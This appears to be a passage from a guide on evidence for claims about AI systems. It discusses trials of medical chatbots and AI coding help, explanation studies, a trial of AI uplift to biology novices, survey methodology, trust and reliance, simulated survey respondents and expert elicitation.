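Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs similar interviewing skills. Some people corrected a chatbot that had misunderstood them, so the failures were not inevitable.

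The trial's design gives good reason to trust the comparison between groups. The researchers preregistered it, though they later added the tests of the models alone and changed the rule for ending recruitment after a technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants. Another 101 people dropped out after starting the main part of the study. This could have biased the results if frustrated chatbot users had left in greater numbers, but each group lost a similar number of people (26, 30, 25 and 20).

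Its external validity is less certain. Participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out ten written scenarios. Someone with real chest pain might converse more carefully, or might panic. Real patients also have to work out which of their symptoms matter. The scenarios included irrelevant details to imitate this, but still described the symptoms in clear sentences that participants could copy.

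### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

A model's score on a question-answering benchmark may not predict how well people do with it in a trial. Bean and colleagues tested the same models on 236 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA that matched the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a topic had little relation to how well people using them did on that topic. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the benchmark while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

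Exam questions give the relevant facts and list possible answers, so a model can score well without drawing information out of a worried person. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap", because someone has already turned the patient's story into a clinical case before the test begins. Noise may also explain part of the weak relation between exam scores and what people achieve with a model. For example, Bean and colleagues found only six MedQA questions about tinnitus, so one lucky guess could raise a model's score on that topic by 17 percentage points.

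A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the part of a person, has to hold a conversation but may still perform differently from real people. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple language and consult each chatbot. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models' average of 56.3% with no user.

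The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about three points higher. The relationship was at least as weak for the other models, and there was none for naming conditions. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

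Real users vary in what they notice, leave out and believe. A single model with a single set of instructions does not reproduce that variety, though a more varied set of simulated patients might come closer. Before using simulated patients as evidence, a developer would need a human trial to show that their results match those of real users. Simulated patients can still help find faults, since a chatbot that misleads an articulate simulated patient is likely to mislead real ones.

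### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it was unclear whether people using them would also do better. Repeating the trial with current models would answer that question, but testing those models without users would not.

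When a model is tested alone, without users, its results depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were right in 63.6% of cases when the format constrained their answers, and in 70.1% when the exchange was more natural. Neither figure measures whether patients would give the model the right facts or follow its advice.

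Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a language model and 32.4% without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did. Medical students have learned which symptoms to report and can judge a list of suggested diagnoses, while the public had trouble with both steps. The trials also used different models and cases, so training may not explain the whole difference.

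According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI launched a public feature in January 2026 that helps people decide how urgently to see a clinician. Yet *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that evidence on symptom checking came mainly from people's own reports, and that studies of whether people would follow the advice mostly measured intentions. The trial by Bean and colleagues shows the risk of relying on such evidence. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

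The 2024 trial undermines the warrant that a model's accuracy when tested alone carries over to the people who use it, but it cannot support a claim that current chatbots fail patients. A hospital that relies on that warrant for a newer model needs evidence from users of that model.

### Developers who believed AI had saved them time

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers can judge if AI helps them. Programmers might seem better placed to do this than patients, because they use AI every day and can see whether the code works. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years.

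The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change the amount of work by, for example, encouraging them to split one job into several. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise without anyone becoming more productive.

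The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it, but the developers believed that AI had cut the time to 80. A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks done with AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the developers' forecasts, which distinguished long tasks from short ones well even though the developers misjudged the effect of AI.

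Developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so to compare the two they have to imagine one of the times. The trial's measured times were also self-reports, because developers recorded how long they had spent on each task. The trial therefore does not show that developers' reports are worthless. Recording how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions, and assigning tasks to the two conditions by coin flip removes the need for that judgement.

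The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and an interval at the stricter 0.5% level in *Principles and Guidelines* would include no slowdown. The finding that developers overestimated the benefit is better supported, since their estimate of a 20% saving lies far outside METR's interval.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also expected better models to change the result even for the same developers.

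### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, on more than 800 tasks. METR used much the same method, but it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
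| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

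Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the saving on the remaining seven is only about 7%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer withheld those tasks before assignment. The experiment might still give an accurate result for the tasks developers submitted, but METR wanted to know about developers' work in general.

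Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI would look too short and AI would look less helpful than it was. Measuring time had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran in the background.

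METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up more than its estimates suggest, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This last design would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but might put off even more of those who rely on AI most. METR also plans to use questionnaires, despite the known problems with self-reports.

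A hospital could have the same problem. If it delays a trial until clinicians depend on the triage tool, the keenest users may refuse to work without it, and managers may consider it unethical to make them. The easiest time to run a trial is while the tool is being introduced, when some wards have it and others are still waiting, and the hospital can choose the order at random.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

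People can misjudge an explanation just as the developers misjudged their speed. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgements of whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

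In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about meals, which is a common way to test comprehension. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for real use. In a second experiment, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, and the rest saw recommendations alone or had no AI.

| Measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
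|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that relied on the prediction test would see no difference in performance. If it asked people making real decisions which explanation they preferred, it would choose the ingredient lists, which left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. An explanation like that could be dangerous in a hospital, even if people liked it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the different results, because predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation.

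In the experiment, people who saw recommendations with explanations decided correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw recommendations alone and 46% for those with no AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 75% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people did better with explanations than without them, but not the claim that people and AI together did better than the AI alone.

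Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud as they made the same decisions, a standard method in usability testing. Eight of them preferred the examples, as the people in the prediction experiment did. Talking about the explanations may have made them more attentive to them. A hospital that uses this method should expect clinicians to read explanations more carefully during the test than they will on a shift.

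The experiments used online workers and a simulated AI that made only six mistakes, so the exact percentages may not carry over to medicine. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. These results are enough to show that preference and comprehension do not reliably predict decisions, but not how often predictions based on them are wrong.

More recent trials with doctors, which Bean and colleagues summarise, tested the AI's advice rather than its explanations. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both trials the AI did better by itself. The doctors apparently had trouble telling when to trust the advice. Explanations are supposed to solve that problem, but these trials do not show whether better explanations would have done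 so. The hospital would have to test its own explanations on triage decisions and include enough cases in which the tool is wrong.

### Trials of dangerous help to novices

A developer may hope that a trial finds no effect, for example when it wants to claim before releasing a model that the model gives novices little help with dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon. When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, the scores gave some support to this claim. Models now outperform experts on several of those benchmarks, so the scores no longer support it.

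The claim that a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is about how much more they can do with the model than with other sources. Testing it requires a human trial in which the control group has ordinary internet access. High benchmark scores do not establish the claim, because laboratory work depends on practical skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

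*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which ran for eight weeks with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them attempted the same laboratory tasks with internet access and no human guidance, and half also had leading language models from mid-2025. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

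Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference was not significant. But people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so the models may have helped modestly, though rarely enough for full success.

The models may still have made a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group that the confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end matters most for a safety claim. The trial is evidence against a tenfold increase in success, but the models could still have more than doubled it. An analysis that the researchers planned after seeing the data pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase for a typical task, again with an upper limit of 2.62. A developer who wants to claim "little help" should decide beforehand how large an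 increase it would accept, then check whether the upper limit falls below that size, as in a non-inferiority test.

Participants' beliefs were again an unreliable measure of how much the models helped. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The answer also depends on the kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes another 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity-related tasks as novices with only the internet. The claim that models give little help may therefore be defensible for laboratory work with mid-2025 models but false for computer-based tasks, so an assurance case should specify which kind of work it covers.

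Keeping such evidence current is difficult. METR (2026), in a post on the lessons of the laboratory trial, points out that companies usually have days or a few weeks between training a model and planning its release, and that four new leading models came out during the trial. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes partial remedies, including standard sets of tasks that researchers can reuse. Testing before release is possible with enough preparation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of an unreleased model, for which the organisers invited more than 7,000 people.

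METR does not know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the danger in real life. A determined person might have years instead of weeks, but might also lack the well-equipped laboratory that the participants had. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them urgently. A finding that a model gives novices little help also goes out of date fastest, because the next model may help them more. If a model already helps novices substantially, its more capable successors probably will too, unless their safeguards prevent it.

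## Surveys as evidence of what people think

The triage tool's assurance case includes the claim that most clinicians in the department find the explanations clear enough to use on a shift. Because this claim is about opinion, a survey of those clinicians can support it directly, and no benchmark or trial can settle it. Surveys can also support claims about preferences, such as which of two screen layouts clinicians would rather have, and about experiences they would notice and remember, such as whether the tool crashed on their last shift.

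Clinicians' survey answers are weaker evidence of what they understand than of what they think, because people often overrate their own understanding. The answers are also weaker evidence of performance, because to judge it clinicians would have to know about mistakes that nobody pointed out to them. They are weak evidence of future behaviour too, because clinicians have to predict at a desk whether they would follow the tool's advice on a night shift.

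### Who answers

A survey's target population is the group the claim is about, and its sampling frame is the list from which researchers choose people. A hospital surveying users of an AI tool might use its staff list as the frame. If the list omits agency nurses, who may have had less training on the tool, the survey cannot support a claim about all the tool's users, however many permanent staff reply.

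The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Suppose the hospital invites all 150 clinicians in the department, 90 reply, and 60 of those find the explanations clear. That is 67% of respondents, but the share of the whole department could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 60 who did not reply find the explanations clear, to 80%, if all of them do. If 130 had replied, 87 of them favourably, the range would be 58% to 71%, and the claim that most clinicians find the explanations clear would be true whatever the other 20 think.

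National surveys start from much longer lists. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits a standing panel from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household it selects the adult with the next birthday, so that the keenest person doesn't always answer (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives two response rates for a February 2026 survey about AI. Of the 5,854 panel members invited, 5,119 (87%) answered. After allowing for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it, the rate was 3%. An assurance case that cites a response rate should state which kind it is.

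### What a margin of error leaves out

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. If the hospital draws 400 patients at random from its records and 60% say they are comfortable with software helping to rank them, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. The plausible range is about 55% to 65%, which supports a claim about "most patients". Halving the margin would take 1,600 patients.

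For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6. Such a gap usually comes from deliberately including extra people from some groups and then weighting the answers. Weighting counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. In a department of nurses and doctors, for example, nurses might be 60% of the staff but 80% of those who reply. If 70% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors who reply find the explanations clear, the raw result is 64%. Weighting the two professions by their true shares lowers it to 58%.

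This correction assumes that the doctors who replied think like those who didn't. It fails when people's opinions on the survey's subject affect whether they reply. Suppose a supplier emails 50,000 users of its app, half of whom find the explanations clear. If 3% of that half and 1% of the others reply, the supplier receives 750 favourable answers and 250 unfavourable ones, and reports that 75% of users find the explanations clear. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, but the result is 25 points too high. If the supplier emails 500,000 people instead, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points and the error is still 25. Weighting by age or sex won't remove the error either if users who find the explanations clear are more likely to reply within every age group and sex.

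Researchers can measure this kind of error only when they know the right answer from another source. Pew Research Center (2023) compares survey estimates with official figures, such as the 47% of voters who chose Donald Trump in 2020. A survey that put his share at 42% would have an error of −5 points. There is no official figure for how many clinicians find an explanation clear, so a reviewer has to judge an attitude survey mostly by how the researchers chose whom to survey.

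Opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for a small reward, also attract fake respondents. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI-run accounts could earn $30,000 a month from such surveys if each survey paid $1. Cheating on Pew's own panel would earn about $22, because each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month. Screening afterwards does not reliably solve the problem. When Pew Research Center (2026) tested three screening methods on opt-in polls, one of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error by removing genuine people.

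### How the questions shape the answers

Even with a well-chosen sample, a badly worded question can give misleading results. "Do you agree that the new explanations are helpful?" will tend to produce a higher figure than a neutral question, because some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them. It also measures helpfulness, when the claim was that the explanations are clear enough to use on a shift. The safest wording repeats the claim's terms and gives the opposite view equal prominence.

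The answer options also affect what a survey can show. If clinicians are asked how clear an AI tool's explanations are, a scale running from "fairly clear" to "extremely clear" gives them no way to say the explanations are unclear. Without an option for "I have not used them", people who have never opened the explanations will guess. The team should decide before the survey whether "fairly clear" counts in favour of the claim. Question order can also affect the result, since a clinician who has just described the tool's worst mistake may judge its explanations more harshly in the next question. Researchers often randomise question order for this reason, and an assurance case should include the full questionnaire so that reviewers can check for these problems.

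### A national survey of attitudes to AI

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The sample came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. The researchers invited 5,650 members in October and November 2024, and 3,513 (62%) answered. Like Pew's 87%, this is a share of people who had already agreed to join a panel. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone because they didn't use the internet or preferred to talk.

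The researchers invited extra people who had low incomes, had few digital skills, or were from Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the UK population. They wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group, but the panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all of them, and 198 replied. By the formula above, a result for this group has a margin of error of about seven points before weighting. That is precise enough to show that Black people were more concerned about facial recognition in policing than the public as a whole (57% against 39%), but not to detect a difference of a few points. The researchers also think the survey under-represents people with few digital skills, because the panel had little information about which members these were.

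Instead of asking about "AI" in general, the survey covered eight uses. The table gives seven of them.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% |
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 50% or less | 86% |
| General-purpose language models | 61% | 63% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% |
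| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% |

An average across these uses would not show what people think of any one of them. Even within health and care, the share who saw a benefit ranges from 36% to 86%. When asked separately about benefits and concerns, people often reported both. For example, most people approved of AI that assesses cancer risk, but 64% worried that professionals would come to rely on it too much.

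The survey is good evidence for claims such as "In late 2024, a large majority of UK residents saw AI that assesses cancer risk from scans as beneficial". A developer of such a tool could cite the survey to argue that the public is open to the idea, but not to argue that the tool is accurate. The survey also offers the triage hospital little evidence, because triage was not among the eight uses and the results don't show whether patients would regard it more like a cancer scan or more like a chatbot.

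Some of the answers are weak evidence even of attitudes. Only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims, so most of those who judged it were reacting to a description they had just read. Their views could change if they or someone they know has a claim refused. In the same survey 58% of people said they had encountered deepfakes, but people can report only the fakes they recognised.

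Comparisons between surveys also need care. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the press release for the survey, leads with 72% of people saying laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. The full report treats such comparisons as only indicative, because the second survey added Northern Ireland and drew its sample differently. Respondents were also predicting how they would feel under laws that do not yet exist.

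A newer survey by DSIT, the British government's technology department, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and found that 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. The triage team could cite this as a reason to tell patients how often the tool is wrong, but the survey does not measure that error rate.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about what they gain from AI. It tried to separate speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful the person's work has become). METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. The speed gain over the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9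 times, even if the website hardly matters to the academic's research.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways and got median gains between 1.4 and 2. The first question asked how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI. The second asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire instead. The third asked about a fraction of the value, and METR designed it to give roughly the inverse of the first, so that "one half" would correspond to "two months". The answers to the first and third differed noticeably, which surprised METR. A company could therefore report a gain of 1.4 or 3 from the same people in the same month, depending on which question it chose.

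The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people METR could easily reach. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and METR suspects that those who finished had thought a lot about the subject or held unusual views. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200.

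Pew's survey is stronger than METR's, although both had low response rates (a cumulative 3% for Pew and 2% for METR). Pew randomly selected households from a sampling frame that covers nearly the whole country, so it can compare its respondents with the population and weight the results. METR had no list of all technical workers to sample from, so its medians describe only the 349 people who responded, and no margin of error can extend them to the profession. With a response rate of 3%, Pew's results could still be quite biased, because people who join panels may differ from their neighbours in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

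METR tried to remove careless answers by giving each response points for suspicious features, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%, or value answers that differed by a factor of three or more. It then removed the 10 responses, out of 359, with the most points. About a third of the responses had no suspicious features. Answers to the three value questions correlated moderately, and METR judged them broadly consistent.

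Consistent answers show that people have a stable belief, but that belief may be false. Suppose AI makes a programmer 1.2 times as productive, but the programmer believes the figure is 2. The answers will be two months, two copies and one half, which agree perfectly but are all wrong for the same reason. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were consistent in this way. Their forecasts and later estimates of time saved differed by only four points, and both were off by about 40 points. Respondents may also notice that several questions measure the same thing and adjust their answers to match.

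Outside information is more revealing. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh probably had AI agents doing a lot of useful work, though METR thought "speed" described the gain better than "value".

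METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have known from the earlier trial that people overestimate the benefit, and corrected or overcorrected their estimates. Another possibility is that AI helps less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, knowing about the overestimation changes what people report, so two companies' surveys could differ because one workforce has read the research.

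METR still recommends surveys. They are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies, which already ask their own staff such questions. They can also address questions that are hard to study otherwise, such as where AI has helped most. Benchmarks may overstate what models do in practice, and trials become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively longer. METR advises defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, not only the people doing the work. It also hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether the 2.5-fold gain in value that the median respondent forecast for March 2027 resembles what they report then.

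That last plan is probably the best use of such a survey. If the same people overestimate by the same proportion each year, the trend in their answers will be right even though each year's estimate is too high. Nobody knows whether the bias stays constant, particularly as people forget what their work was like before AI. For now, the survey supports the claim that these 349 people believe AI has substantially increased the value of their work, which is a reason to measure whether it has.

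### Trust and appropriate reliance

Developers often want to claim that users trust their system, and a questionnaire can measure that trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude to the system as a whole, from reliance, which is what a person does with each piece of advice. Safety depends on *appropriate* reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who trusts a system completely and accepts all its advice will accept the wrong advice too.

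Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured 223 dermatologists' trust in an AI system and their reliance on its advice. Each doctor judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice, and could then change the answer. The researchers controlled when the advice was wrong. The doctors also completed a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

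In 1,384 cases, a doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. The doctors switched to the correct answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 487 (86%). The AI therefore led to 139 corrections and 82 new mistakes, a net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions. That is about the one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy that Küper and colleagues report.

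Reported trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much the doctors relied on the AI. Doctors who reported more trust accepted more of the correct advice but resisted less of the wrong advice. A hospital that campaigns to raise trust in its triage tool could therefore see its survey scores improve while clinicians catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. Whether patients would benefit overall depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with a clinician, which the trust score does not measure. The doctors were volunteers who answered a mass email, so the percentages may not apply to dermatologists in general. The comparison between trust and reliance within the group is less affected by this.

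In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one explained that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust score can therefore be a sign of careful use. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small pilot in which clinicians, most of them nurses, gave lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones.

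People may also have no way to learn how much trust a system deserves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. An emergency nurse often doesn't find out what happened to a patient after triage, so a department's trust in its triage tool may reflect how confident the tool sounds. A claim that clinicians rely on the tool appropriately needs a user study.

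### Answers from simulated respondents

Surveys of real people are slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer as a given population would. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how many interviews this could save. They define a model's worth as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answers would be equally accurate:

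r = V / G

V is the average variance of one person's answer, and G is the model's average squared error. On a question that splits a population 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model with a G of 0.021 would be about as accurate as a survey of 23 randomly chosen people (0.48 / 0.021), and would typically miss each percentage by about 10 points.

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from established surveys and found that each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Some of those results may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after training had ended. On these questions, the range was 7 to 49, probably because the newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

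Using several models hardly helps, because they make similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were about as informative as asking 25 people, while the best model alone was about as informative as asking 23. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their answers are right.

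The calculations also show that simulation helps most when a survey has few respondents. If a model is as informative as r randomly chosen respondents, the best combination of the model and a survey of n such respondents is as informative as a survey of n + r. For the hospital with 400 patients, adding a model equivalent to 23 respondents would reduce the margin of error only from 4.8 to about 4.7 points. With ten respondents, the model would make a large difference on average, but the hospital could not count on it for any one question, since a tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error. An attitude claim in an assurance case usually rests on one or two questions about a new product, so a model's average accuracy on hundreds of other questions is weak evidence that it will be accurate on those.

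Models estimate survey results more accurately when researchers give them some real answers. In a set of weekly American polls, the best model was as accurate as a survey of 31 people without any real results, and of about 50 people when given the results for half of the same survey. For results within a subgroup, such as one age group, the equivalent sample rose from 27 to 163 people when the model was given the overall result, which researchers still have to obtain by interviewing enough people.

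"Digital twins", each of which imitates one real person using that person's profile and earlier answers, can match individuals fairly well and still give inaccurate totals, because their errors may all lean the same way. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project whose twins matched 72% of the answers given by the people they imitated, which was 88% as often as those people matched their own answers when asked twice. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, report that Pew's surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. A hospital using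 twins to check whether any group of patients objects to its tool could therefore miss a real objection or find one that patients don't hold.

Simulated survey data can be checked against election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 races, simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. This result carries less weight than those of Bang and colleagues because it covers only 14 races and Verasight sells surveys of real people.

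Using simulated respondents to prepare a survey has better support. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered a model's predictions for 22 new questions before a survey in the Baltimore area began, so the model could not have memorised the results. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and was even better at predicting which would divide city from county residents (0.88). It did badly at ranking them by the difference between conservatives and liberals, which was small on these local topics. Some of its percentages were also far off. For example, it predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past day, when 37.5% had.

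A ranking like this can help a team drop a question that nearly everyone would answer the same way. The triage team could use a model to pick the best ten of 40 draft questions, then ask its clinicians those ten. To support the claim that most of its clinicians find the explanations clear, the team still needs answers from the clinicians themselves, and surveying a department of 150 people takes little effort.

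## Staff and expert judgement as evidence of capability

A hospital that asks clinicians whether its triage tool could sort patients overnight without a nurse is using their judgement to measure what the tool can do. This differs from asking whether they find the tool's explanations clear, where the claim is about the clinicians themselves.

Teams tend to rely on this kind of judgement when no test can settle the claim. The existing tests may be too easy, the work may be too long and vague to mark automatically, or the claim may concern what a system could do after improvements that nobody has made yet. Some judgements are based on close observation. To assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic, which develops Claude, had more than a dozen specialists probe the model on every stage from the first idea to release. They found that it summarised research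 quickly but invented references and did not reliably produce original ideas. People have much less evidence when they judge whether a model could do a colleague's job in three months' time.

### What structured elicitation adds

Structured elicitation methods collect expert judgements in a form that others can check. Experts answer separately, give probabilities instead of words, and answer some questions whose outcomes are later used to measure their accuracy.

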